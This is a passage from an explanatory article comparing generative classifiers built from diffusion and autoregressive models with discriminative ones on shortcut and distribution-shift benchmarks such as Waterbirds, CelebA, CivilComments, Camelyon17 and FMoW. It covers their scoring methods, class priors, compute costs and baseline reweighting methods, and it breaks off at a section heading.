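# Generative classifiers on spurious-correlation and subpopulation-shift benchmarks

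## Shortcuts, shifted test sets and two kinds of classifier

A generative classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how probable an input would be under each class, then chooses the class that makes the input most probable. Trained on photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, for example, it learns what photographs of each kind look like and labels a new photograph accordingly. Most image and text classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn to output the probability of each label directly, without modeling the input itself. The generative approach is much older than deep learning. Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work in 1936, and the naive Bayes classifier are both generative. Neural networks displaced such methods, partly because there were no good generative models of images or text. Diffusion models and large language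 models now fill that gap.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, reported that classifiers built from these newer models rely less on misleading cues than discriminative classifiers trained on the same data. Other experiments, published between 2022 and 2026, have found a smaller advantage, no advantage, or a disadvantage. Interpreting these results requires knowing the test sets, which differ widely in what counts as a misleading cue and how strong it is.

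### Waterbirds

The simplest of the test sets is artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenery from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the resulting counts, and *ExMap* (2024) has the same figures.

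| Bird | Background | Training images | A rule that looks only at the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | always right |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | always wrong |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | always wrong |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | always right |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%). It is wrong on every waterbird over land and every landbird over water. Trained networks usually fall between this rule and a classifier that recognises the birds themselves. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network that was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background.

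The bird's shape is a *core feature*, which determines the label even when the test data differ from the training data. The background is a *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, which is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be at test time. A *group* consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. The shortcut gives the right label in the majority groups (landbirds on land, waterbirds on water) and the wrong one in the minority groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any group.

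Sagawa and colleagues focus on the worst group because they assume that the test data may contain the four groups in any proportions. Accuracy on such a mixture is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. It reaches that minimum when the test data contain only the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy however the proportions change, as long as the groups themselves stay the same.

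Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted, so two published averages are comparable only if they use the same weights. The validation and test sets put half of each kind of bird on each background, because a test set with the training proportions would have too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them reliably. The background-only rule scores 50% on such a set. Sagawa and colleagues report an average that weights each group by its share of the training data, which raises the rule's score to 95%. Only the weighted average is *in-distribution* (ID) accuracy, meaning accuracy on test data drawn like the training data. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data drawn differently.

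A smaller problem is that some of the birds are mislabelled, as LaBonte and colleagues note. Their table also lists 2,225 test landbirds on each background, but that number would need to be 2,255 to match the total of 5,794 test images given in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

### Two kinds of shift, and a way to measure robustness

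Waterbirds is an example of *subpopulation shift*: the test data contain the same groups as the training data in other proportions. Under *domain shift* the test data come from a source absent from training, such as a new hospital. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts taken from real applications, express both with one formula. They treat the training data as a mixture of domains,

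P_train = Σ_d q_d P_d,

where P_d is the distribution of data from domain d and q_d is that domain's share. The test data are another mixture with other shares. If every test domain has some share in the training data, the shift is a subpopulation shift. If the test domains all have a training share of zero, it is a domain shift (their name for this problem is "domain generalization"). The border is soft, since a domain may turn up in training so rarely that it might as well be absent.

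The difference between subpopulation shift and domain shift affects how a better training method can help. Under subpopulation shift, the training set contains examples that contradict the shortcut, such as 240 images in Waterbirds, and a method can succeed by making better use of them. Under domain shift, there may be no such examples, so the classifier must have learned something that happens to also work in the new domain.

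Yang and colleagues make a finer division, into four kinds of shift. A dataset has a *spurious correlation* if some attribute is correlated with the label in training but not in the test data. It has *attribute imbalance* if some values of the attribute are rare in training, and *class imbalance* if some labels are rare. It requires *attribute generalization* if the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training. Most real datasets combine several of these. Waterbirds, for example, has the first three.

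Comparing two classifiers on shifted data has a trap in it. A classifier that is better in general will usually be better on the shifted data as well, and this says nothing about whether it handles the shift any better. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 image classifiers and found that, for ordinary ones, accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on a newly collected test set almost perfectly. They therefore define *effective robustness* as

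ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that an ordinary classifier with ID accuracy x would reach. They obtain β by fitting a line through the ordinary classifiers, with both accuracies on a logit scale.

Suppose that ordinary classifiers with 80% ID accuracy reach 60% OOD, and that those with 90% reach 74%. A new classifier that scores 80% ID and 68% OOD lies above the line and has an effective robustness of 8 points. Another that scores 90% and 74% lies on the line and has an effective robustness of zero, even though it is more accurate than the first on both test sets. To address this problem, Taori and colleagues added a second measure, *relative robustness*, which is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention produces. They want an intervention to score above zero on both.

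On the smaller benchmarks described below, experimenters draw the line from whichever discriminative models they chose to train, and worst-group accuracy often replaces OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. Taori and colleagues warn that on other shifts the baseline may follow a different trend and may depend on more than ID accuracy, for example on the type of network. Being "above the line" is a weaker finding when the line comes from a few scattered points than when it comes from their 78 ordinary ImageNet models.

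### The other benchmarks

Li and colleagues base their main comparison on Waterbirds and four more datasets, and add two from a suite called BREEDS in an appendix.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Planted or natural | Shift | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | Planted | Subpopulation | Worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA | Gender | Natural | Subpopulation | Worst-group accuracy |
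| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic identity | Natural | Subpopulation | Worst-group accuracy |
| Camelyon17 | Look of a hospital's slides | Natural | Domain | Average accuracy at a new hospital |
| FMoW | None singled out | Natural | Domain (years) and subpopulation (regions) | Worst-region accuracy in later years |
| Living-17, Entity-30 | None singled out | None planted | Subclasses absent from training | Average accuracy on the new subclasses |

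**CelebA** has 162,770 celebrity portraits in its training set. The task is to tell whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. LaBonte and colleagues count 71,629 women and 66,874 men without blond hair, 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, who make up less than 1% of the data. This imbalance was not created deliberately. Only about 2% of the men are blond, but most of the women aren't blond either (24% are), so a classifier that used only gender would do best to answer "not blond" every time. That gives 85% average accuracy and 0% on blond people of either gender. The test set contains 180 blond men, so one portrait changes accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point.

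**CivilComments** is the only text dataset. It contains comments that readers left under online articles, 269,038 for training and 133,782 for testing, with no article appearing in both sets. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and the majority vote decides whether it counts as toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a group such as women, Muslims or Black people in the comment, regardless of who wrote it. Koh and colleagues take eight identities and split the comments that mention each one by label, which makes sixteen overlapping groups. The smallest group in the test set, toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam, has 520 comments. Some researchers merge the eight identities into a single yes-or-no feature, which makes four groups. LaBonte and colleagues do this, so they don't report scores from papers that use the sixteen groups beside their own.

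The group counts from LaBonte and colleagues allow a rough comparison, using odds ratios, of how strong the shortcut is in each of these datasets. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. It is about 359 for waterbirds and water, 15 for blond hair and being a woman, and 2.3 for toxicity and the mention of an identity. The toxicity ratio comes from rates of 16% among comments that mention an identity and 8% among the others.

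A low worst-group score on CivilComments may therefore have little to do with identity. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, and a classifier can do badly on them just because they are rare. When Koh and colleagues balanced toxic and non-toxic comments during training, without using the identity labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%. Yang and colleagues likewise list CivilComments under attribute imbalance and class imbalance, but not under spurious correlation. CivilComments is still a useful test, but success on it is weak evidence that a classifier can resist a shortcut as strong as the one in Waterbirds.

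It is also odd to call CelebA and CivilComments "shifted", because their test sets have nearly the same proportions as their training sets. Of the four datasets that LaBonte and colleagues study, only Waterbirds has test data distributed differently from its training data. For CelebA and CivilComments, the shift comes entirely from the scoring, which treats one group as though it were the whole test set.

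**Camelyon17** is a pathology dataset of 96-by-96-pixel patches from microscope images of lymph-node tissue, each labelled by whether its central region contains tumour. Koh and colleagues used 50 slides from five Dutch hospitals. They trained on 302,436 patches from three hospitals, validated on a fourth and tested on 85,054 patches from the fifth, which they chose because its patches looked the most distinctive. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and earlier work suggests that staining is the main source of variation. To check that the test patches were not just harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training set, and accuracy on the remaining nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

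The shortcut here is harder to pin down than a background. Koh and colleagues kept equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from every hospital, so knowing the hospital does not help predict the label. But a particular colour or texture may indicate tumour under the training hospitals' stains and not under another stain. Nobody has labelled which patches contain such a cue, so performance can only be measured on average, not by group. That average also varies widely between runs. Ten training runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the test hospital, so a five-point lead from single runs could easily be due to chance. Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs per method on this dataset, compared with three for most of the others.

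**FMoW** (Functional Map of the World) consists of satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. The 76,863 training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the 22,108 OOD test images from 2016 onwards. The figure of 523,846 images that is sometimes quoted is the size of the collection from which Koh and colleagues drew; their own splits total 141,696. The score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions, which in practice is the accuracy for Africa.

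The small number of African training images is a poor explanation for this, since Oceania also has few images and shows no such drop. The regional gap also appears only when the years change. An ordinary classifier was 69% accurate on African test images from the training years, which was better than its average, but 32% accurate on those from later years. Koh and colleagues suspect that part of the gap comes from a different mix of categories, as African images include many more single residential units and far fewer recreational facilities. Doing better on FMoW would be welcome, but it would not show that a method had avoided a shortcut.

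**Living-17 and Entity-30** come from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), a suite of benchmarks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The benchmarks group ImageNet's classes into broader superclasses. Classifiers train on some of the original classes in each superclass and are tested on the rest. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and be tested on Dalmatians. Living-17 has 17 superclasses of living things, such as "ape" and "bear", with four subclasses each. Yang and colleagues count 39,780 training images and 1,700 test images in it. Entity-30 has 30 broader superclasses, such as "fruit" and "carnivore", with eight subclasses each.

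Santurkar and colleagues call this subpopulation shift, but their test subclasses don't appear in the training data. The benchmark is therefore closer to domain shift in Koh and colleagues' formulation, and Yang and colleagues classify Living-17 as attribute generalization. Standard classifiers lost more than 30% in accuracy in most cases. People who sorted images from two superclasses at a time lost hardly any accuracy on these two datasets, so the categories are coherent. But the benchmark has no misleading cue. A classifier needs to learn features that poodles share with Dalmatians, and it could fail to learn them without ever having used a shortcut.

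### What the two classifiers learn

Write x for the input and y for the label. A *discriminative classifier* is a model trained to output p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input. The ordinary way to train one is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which makes the average loss over the training set as small as possible and applies no correction for shortcuts. A *generative classifier* is a model of p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label, for each class. Bayes' rule turns this into a classifier:

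p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x).

The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest p(x | y) p(y), where p(y) is how common class y is.

Yang and colleagues use the same rule to show where a shortcut gets in. They describe an input as core features x_core plus other attributes a, and rewrite the probability of the label as a product of three factors:

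p(y | x) = [p(x_core | y) / p(x_core)] × [p(a | y, x_core) / p(a | x_core)] × p(y).

They assume that the relation between the core features and the label stays the same when the data change, so the first factor does not change. A spurious correlation affects the second factor, which exceeds one for a label whenever the attribute is more common with that label than without it. Class imbalance affects the third factor.

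The usual argument is that the two kinds of classifier treat the second factor differently because they must learn different things to reduce their training loss. On Waterbirds, a discriminative model doesn't need to learn much. Guessing labels at their overall frequencies gives a log loss of 0.78 bits per training image, and a model that knows only the background reaches 0.24. The shortcut thus removes about 70% of the loss before the network has learned anything about birds. Once the network fits the majority images with confidence, they contribute almost no gradient, the signal used to update the network, and little remains to push it towards the shape of the bird. There are still 240 exceptions, but a large network can memorise them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that models tend to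 favour solutions that require memorising fewer examples, and that this can make larger models worse on minority groups.

A generative model's loss covers the whole image, so errors on the duck would still add to the loss even if the model got the lake exactly right. Li and colleagues therefore expect generative classifiers to keep learning core features after a discriminative model has stopped, and they report gradient measurements that fit this account.

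The trouble is that accounting for a feature is a different thing from ignoring it when classifying. A perfect model of the Waterbirds training data would include the fact that 95% of landbirds are on land and only 5% of waterbirds are. Bayes' rule then puts that fact to work. Because the assignment of backgrounds depended only on the class of the bird, the evidence from shape and the evidence from background simply multiply. For a bird on land, the odds of "waterbird" against "landbird" are

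[p(shape | waterbird) / p(shape | landbird)] × (0.050 / 0.950) × (0.232 / 0.768).

The last two factors multiply to about 1/62, so the shape has to be more than 62 times as probable for a waterbird as for a landbird before the classifier predicts "waterbird". On the test set, where the background carries no information, a factor of about 3.5 would be enough. The ideal generative classifier for the training data therefore relies heavily on the shortcut.

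The ideal discriminative classifier does the same, because Bayes' rule is an identity and two perfect models of the same training data agree on every image. If generative classifiers are more robust, the reason must be how imperfect models behave after training on limited data.

A generative classifier could still overcome a threshold of 62 to 1. A sharp picture of a duck could be millions of times more probable under a good model of waterbirds than under a good model of landbirds, and then the forest behind it would hardly affect the classification. But a trained model may not get that much evidence from the bird, and could just as well become very good at modeling foliage.

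Li and colleagues acknowledge that learning both kinds of feature does not mean using them equally. They further hypothesise that generative classifiers give more weight to the features that agree with the label most consistently. In Waterbirds, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, so the hypothesis predicts that a generative classifier will give more weight to the bird than to the background only if it can recognise the bird's shape more reliably than that.

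## Building a classifier from a diffusion or autoregressive model

To classify an input x with a diffusion model or a language model, we run the model with each candidate label y and compare the resulting scores for log p(x | y), since neither model outputs a label directly. A language model computes log p(x | y) exactly in one run per label, while a diffusion model needs many runs per label and only approximates it.

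### Images: scoring a label by how well it helps remove noise

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Training begins at the other end. It takes a clean image x, draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution, and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The time step t, usually a whole number from 1 to 1,000, sets the amount of noise. The fixed number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so x_1 looks like the original image and x_1000 looks like static. A neural network ε_θ receives the noisy image, the time step and the label, and estimates the noise. Its training loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over random time steps and noises:

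E_{t,ε} ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖².

The label matters because noise hides part of the image. If only a blurry shape of a waterbird remains, the label "waterbird" helps the network predict what was there, and a wrong label makes the prediction worse. The correct label should therefore give a lower error on average.

The error is also related to probability. The model defines p(x | y) as the total probability of all the denoising paths that end in x. Nobody can compute that total, but its logarithm has a lower bound, the *evidence lower bound*, that splits into one term per time step. Each term compares two normal distributions over the slightly cleaner image: the true one, given x, and the network's prediction. If both have the same variance, the divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between their means, which is proportional to the squared error in the estimated noise.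 Apart from a small term for the final step, this gives

log p(x | y) ≥ −Σ_t w_t E_ε ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖² + C,

where the weights w_t are fixed and C is the same for every label. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, drop the small term and set every weight to 1, as most training does. The score becomes

log p(x | y) ≈ −E_{t,ε} ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖² + C.

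The formula in the later paper by Li and colleagues is missing the minus sign, but their procedure correctly chooses the label with the lowest error.

Changing the weights means the score is no longer a bound on the log-probability, but it improves classification. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) scored the same ImageNet diffusion model both ways and obtained 75.1% accuracy with equal weights and 66.3% with the weights of the true bound. The true bound puts most weight on nearly clean images, where the input already contains almost all of the image and the label adds little, which may be why it does worse.

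A model can classify well without generating good images. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on CelebA already had 90% class-balanced accuracy when its samples still had obvious flaws. The model only has to give the image a higher probability under the correct label than under the others, even if all of those probabilities are inaccurate. Sudakov and colleagues report that the larger version of one image generator produced better images than the smaller version but classified worse (55.9% against 64.0%). Loss on held-out images is a better guide to accuracy than image quality is. In Li and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose as that loss fell, then dropped when the model began to overfit.

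### The Diffusion Classifier procedure

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues call their method Diffusion Classifier. It requires no training beyond that of the diffusion model:

1. Draw a set of pairs, each consisting of a time step and a noise.
2. Make one noisy copy of the test image for each pair.
3. Run the network on every noisy copy with every candidate label, and record the squared errors.
4. Average the errors for each label and choose the label with the lowest average.

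Every label is scored on the same noisy copies of the image because the error depends much more on the time step and the noise than on the label. If each label had its own noise and time steps, that variation would hide the difference between labels. The following made-up errors show this for a photograph of a waterbird.

| Draw | Error with "waterbird" | Error with "landbird" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
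| 1 | 112 | 115 | 3 |
| 2 | 64 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 151 | 152 | 1 |
| 4 | 87 | 91 | 4 |
| Average | 103.5 | 106.0 | 2.5 |

"Waterbird" has the lower score on every draw, by 2.5 on average. If the classifier had scored "waterbird" only on draws 1 and 3, and "landbird" only on draws 2 and 4, the averages would be 131.5 and 78.5, and "landbird" would win by a wide margin only because it got the easier draws.

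The variance of a difference is Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B). The covariance is zero when the draws are separate, but when they are shared, the covariance term cancels nearly all of the other two because a draw that is hard for one label is also hard for the other. In the example, the difference of 2.5 has a standard error of about 0.6 with four shared draws, versus about 26 with four separate draws per label. Matching the precision of the shared draws would take about 1,600 times as many separate draws.

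Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues saw the same pattern when they scored a real image of a Great Pyrenees dog with the labels "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed". The errors varied widely from one noise sample to another, but the gap between the two labels' errors varied much less. They report that without sharing noise samples across labels, even thousands of draws could not separate classes reliably.

Using the same noise for every label reduces the randomness but does not remove it. A single noise sample can still give the wrong label, so the classifier has to average over many. The choice of time steps also matters. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues got the best accuracy from a single time step when they used a medium amount of noise, around t = 500. With more runs, spreading them evenly over the whole range worked better than repeating the steps near the middle.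 Sudakov and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet, where 200 runs per label gave 76.8% accuracy with 200 time steps and one noise sample each, and 74.9% with 50 time steps and four samples each.

### Text: scoring a label by how well it predicts the words

An autoregressive language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it. Most such models begin every sequence with the same start token. Li and colleagues add one new token per class to the vocabulary and put it in the start token's place, so that a toxic comment in the training set begins with the "toxic" token. They then train the model in the usual way to predict the text. The probability of a comment x with tokens x_1, …, x_n is

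log p(x | y) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, y).

The text is already known, so the model can score every position at once and compute all the terms of this sum in one run. Classifying a comment as toxic or non-toxic therefore takes two runs, one with each class token. Each run gives an exact log-probability under the model, without random sampling.

Here is a made-up example for the comment "what a stupid article", treating each word as one token.

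| Token | Probability after "toxic" | Probability after "non-toxic" | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.00 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| stupid | 0.020 | 0.004 | +1.61 |
| article | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Whole comment | 0.000002 | 0.0000005 | +1.39 |

The comment is four times as probable under "toxic", almost entirely because of one word. In longer comments, small differences can add up, because every token enters the sum. If each token of a 300-token comment is 1% more probable under "non-toxic", the comment is about 20 times as probable under that label, which would outweigh the word "stupid" here. A generative text classifier's prediction can therefore depend on style or topic as well as on insults.

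The method requires the label to come before the text, so that the model can compare the text's probability under different labels. A *pseudo-generative classifier* puts the label after the text and predicts it in one pass, so it doesn't make this comparison.

### The class prior

Under Bayes' rule, the classifier chooses the label y with the largest log p(x | y) + log p(y). Many implementations omit log p(y), which amounts to assuming a *uniform prior*, where all classes are equally common. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues call this choice natural. It is harmless on a balanced dataset but can change the predicted label on an imbalanced one.

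About 11% of the training comments in CivilComments are toxic, so the prior log-odds of "toxic" are log(0.11 / 0.89) ≈ −2.09. With this prior, a classifier labels a comment toxic only if the comment is more than eight times as probable under "toxic" as under "non-toxic". "What a stupid article" is four times as probable, which adds log 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds. With a uniform prior, the probability of "toxic" is 80% and the classifier labels the comment toxic. With the training-set prior, the log-odds are 1.39 − 2.09 = −0.70, so the probability is 33% and the classifier labels the comment non-toxic.

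Neither prior is better for every purpose. Suppose that the difference in log-probability between "toxic" and "non-toxic" follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, centred on +2 for toxic comments and on −2 for the others. The same model then gives these accuracies:

| Prior | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Training set (11% toxic) | 48% | 98% | 92% |

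The training-set prior maximises average accuracy as long as the class proportions stay the same at test time. Using a uniform prior instead lowers average accuracy by 8 points and raises accuracy on the rare class by 36 points. Since the worst group in an imbalanced dataset often belongs to the rare class, omitting the prior can raise worst-group accuracy without changing how the model uses the shortcut.

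The choice of prior affects how to interpret Li and colleagues' results. Their pseudocode multiplies by p(y), but in their descriptions both classifiers simply choose the label with the lowest loss, which implies a uniform prior. A discriminative classifier instead learns the training-set prior, unless the experimenter balances the classes or corrects its outputs afterwards. On CivilComments, where about 89% of comments are non-toxic, their generative classifier had better worst-group accuracy than ordinary discriminative training (61.4% against 53.3%) but much lower average accuracy (79.8% against 90.6%). A uniform prior would produce this kind of trade-off, so part of the worst-group gain may come from the prior. Koh and colleagues' large gain from balancing the classes on the same dataset shows that this effect can be large.

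The prior log-odds of the rarer class are about −1.7 on CelebA, −1.2 on Waterbirds and zero on Camelyon17, so switching to a uniform prior changes nothing on Camelyon17. A uniform prior also doesn't correct for the shortcut. For a bird on land, an ideal classifier with the training prior predicts "waterbird" only if the bird's appearance favors that class by more than 62 to 1. A uniform prior lowers this threshold to 19 to 1, which is due entirely to the background.

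Adding the training-set prior to a diffusion classifier is difficult because the classifier's score isn't in units of log-probability. Li and colleagues run their diffusion model on a compressed encoding of each image, which consists of 4,096 numbers. The same label has the lowest squared error whether the error is summed or averaged over those numbers, but averaging makes the differences between labels 4,096 times smaller. A log-prior of −1.2 might then outweigh any evidence from the image. Using a non-uniform prior sensibly would require first fitting a scale factor on validation data.

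### Cost

Training takes modest compute. Li and colleagues train a 395-million-parameter diffusion model from scratch on each image dataset, using a standard U-Net and the default settings for image generation. Each model takes about three days on a single A6000 workstation graphics card. Their text models have 15 or 42 million parameters and take up to two days. They had no default settings for these, so they chose the learning rate and regularisation by how well the model predicted the text.

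Classifying images is the expensive part. Li and colleagues use 100 noises per class, so an image from Waterbirds, CelebA or Camelyon17 needs 2 × 100 = 200 passes through the network. A discriminative classifier needs one pass, usually through a much smaller network. For the 62 categories of FMoW, they use a staged scheme from Diffusion Classifier. They score every category on 100 noises, keep the five with the lowest errors, and score those on 400 more:

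62 × 100 + 5 × 400 = 8,200 passes per image.

Using all 500 noises for every category would take 31,000 passes per image. Even with the staged scheme, the 22,108 OOD test images of FMoW require about 181 million passes. The staged scheme can also eliminate the correct category in the first stage, and it doesn't reconsider eliminated categories. Li and colleagues describe the computation needed for classification as "impractically high", especially for diffusion models. With Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet image into one of 1,000 classes.

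One way later work reduces this computation is by rejecting unlikely classes sooner. *Just Leaf It* (2024) arranges the classes in a hierarchy and discards whole branches early, which makes classification up to 60% faster at similar accuracy. This helps with ImageNet, which has many classes, but not with a choice between two classes, because there are no branches to discard.

Reducing the computation in each pass has brought only modest savings. *BiGain* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) merges or downsamples parts of the image representation inside the network. The full model classified pet breeds with 81.0% accuracy. One version cut computation by about 10% but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and another cut computation by 14% but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

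A third approach needs fewer noises. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Noise Matters*, replace the random noise with one learned from a few labelled images, plus an adjustment that a small network computes for each test image. With two training images per class, this beat averaging over five random noises across eight datasets, at about a fifth of the computation. Diffusion models that can generate an image in very few steps do not necessarily score images accurately. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, found that MeanFlow, a model of this kind, was 50.3% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 86.3% for an ordinary diffusion model with the same number of draws. Sudakov and colleagues also found that MeanFlow did much worse at a comparable running time.

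Replacing diffusion with an autoregressive model reduces computation the most. An autoregressive model can score an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, as it would text, with one pass per class. Chen and colleagues use a model that represents an image at several resolutions, from coarse to fine. The first five resolutions contain only 55 of the 680 tokens but are often enough to rule out classes that look very different. Their classifier narrows the candidates to ten using these coarse tokens, then to three using all 680, and chooses among the three by averaging scores over slightly perturbed versions of the image. They measured computation in billions of arithmetic operations (GFLOPs) per image.

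| Classifier | GFLOPs per image | Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 4.1 | 91.9% |
| Diffusion, 25 draws per class | 286,288 | 86.3% |
| Diffusion, staged (25 draws, then 250 for the top five) | 415,056 | 90.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' autoregressive classifier | 4,649 | 89.3% |

This classifier uses 1/89 of the compute of the staged diffusion classifier and scores one point lower, but it still uses over 1,000 times as much compute as ResNet-50. It also lost the robustness that made diffusion attractive. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, it scored 34.0%, compared with 53.7% for the staged diffusion classifier and 45.5% for ResNet-50.

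Sudakov and colleagues got better results with an autoregressive model that can predict image tokens in any order. Their classifier averages the log-probability of the image over 20 random orders, using the same orders for every class for the same reason that diffusion classifiers share noises. Averaging raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.2% with one order to 81.3%, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion classifier of similar size. The autoregressive classifier was also up to 25 times faster. A two-class problem would take 40 passes instead of 200. On CelebA and FMoW, its worst-group accuracy was either higher than the diffusion classifier's or less than a point lower.

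Some of these methods also train the classifier to separate the classes. Wang and Chen learn their noise by minimizing a classification loss, and Chen and colleagues fine-tune their model to make images less probable under wrong labels. Either step rewards any cue that distinguishes the classes in the training data, including a shortcut. When Chen and colleagues tested the fine-tuning alone, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 83.3% to 88.7%, while accuracy on sketches fell from 36.0% to 34.8%. The effect may depend on the task. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports that a margin-based training method improved both accuracy and robustness to distribution shift. But a classifier tuned in this way is no longer purely generative, so its results do not isolate the effect of modeling p(x | y).

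## Choosing the baselines and selecting models fairly

Published worst-group accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds range from 6.9% to 85.5%, even though the networks were trained on the same images. The experiments differ mainly in whether the network starts from pretrained weights and how the experimenters chose which trained network to report. These choices can matter more than whether the classifier is generative or discriminative.

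Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch on the benchmark's training set. They chose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and decided when to stop training based on accuracy on in-distribution validation data, with each class weighted equally. They used no group labels because they think it is unrealistic to know in advance how the test data will differ. Every method followed the same rules, but some baselines became known for results obtained under much more favorable ones.

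### How the baselines work

ERM needs only the class labels. The other baselines change how much each training example counts.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure* (LfF), train two networks side by side and make the first one rely on the shortcut on purpose. It minimises the generalized cross-entropy

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, that factor is 0.93 for an image the network already gets right with 90% confidence, and 0.20 for an image whose correct label has a probability of only 10%. The biased network therefore learns mostly from easy images, which in Waterbirds should be those with a matching background.

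The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy but weights each image by

w = log p_B / (log p_B + log p_D),

where p_B and p_D are the probabilities that the biased network and the second network give to the correct label. Suppose that these are 5% and 40% for a waterbird on land. The weight is then 0.77. For a waterbird on water with 95% and 80%, it is only 0.19.

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does something similar in two separate stages. It first trains an ordinary network for a limited time and lists the training images that the network misclassifies. It then trains a new network on a dataset that repeats each of those images many times. On Waterbirds, the paper's reported rates imply a list of about 257 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 69 of the 184 landbirds on water. Over half the list, about 136 images, shows waterbirds on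 water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. These images are probably listed because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's success comes from balancing the classes.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) use reweighting by class (RWY), which samples training examples so that each class appears equally often. On Waterbirds, each waterbird image is then sampled 3.3 times as often as each landbird image. But 95% of the waterbirds still have water behind them, so the background remains just as useful for predicting the label.

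Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) targets the shortcut more directly. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks often learn the core features but give them too little weight. A pretrained network they fine-tuned on Waterbirds with ERM reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy. When they replaced the test images' backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%.

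DFR therefore keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer, which turns features into a label. The new layer is a logistic regression fitted to held-out images, with an equal number from each group. On Waterbirds this means 133 validation images from each of the four groups, or 532 in all. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

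Assembling those 532 images requires group labels. Without them, Li and colleagues follow Yang and colleagues in balancing the classes instead, and report the result in a row named "RWY/DFR". Readers who know DFR's usual results could easily misread that row. This class-balanced version scores 31.6% on Waterbirds, about the same as ERM (32.2%), because class balancing leaves the link between bird and background intact.

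### Selecting a model without group labels

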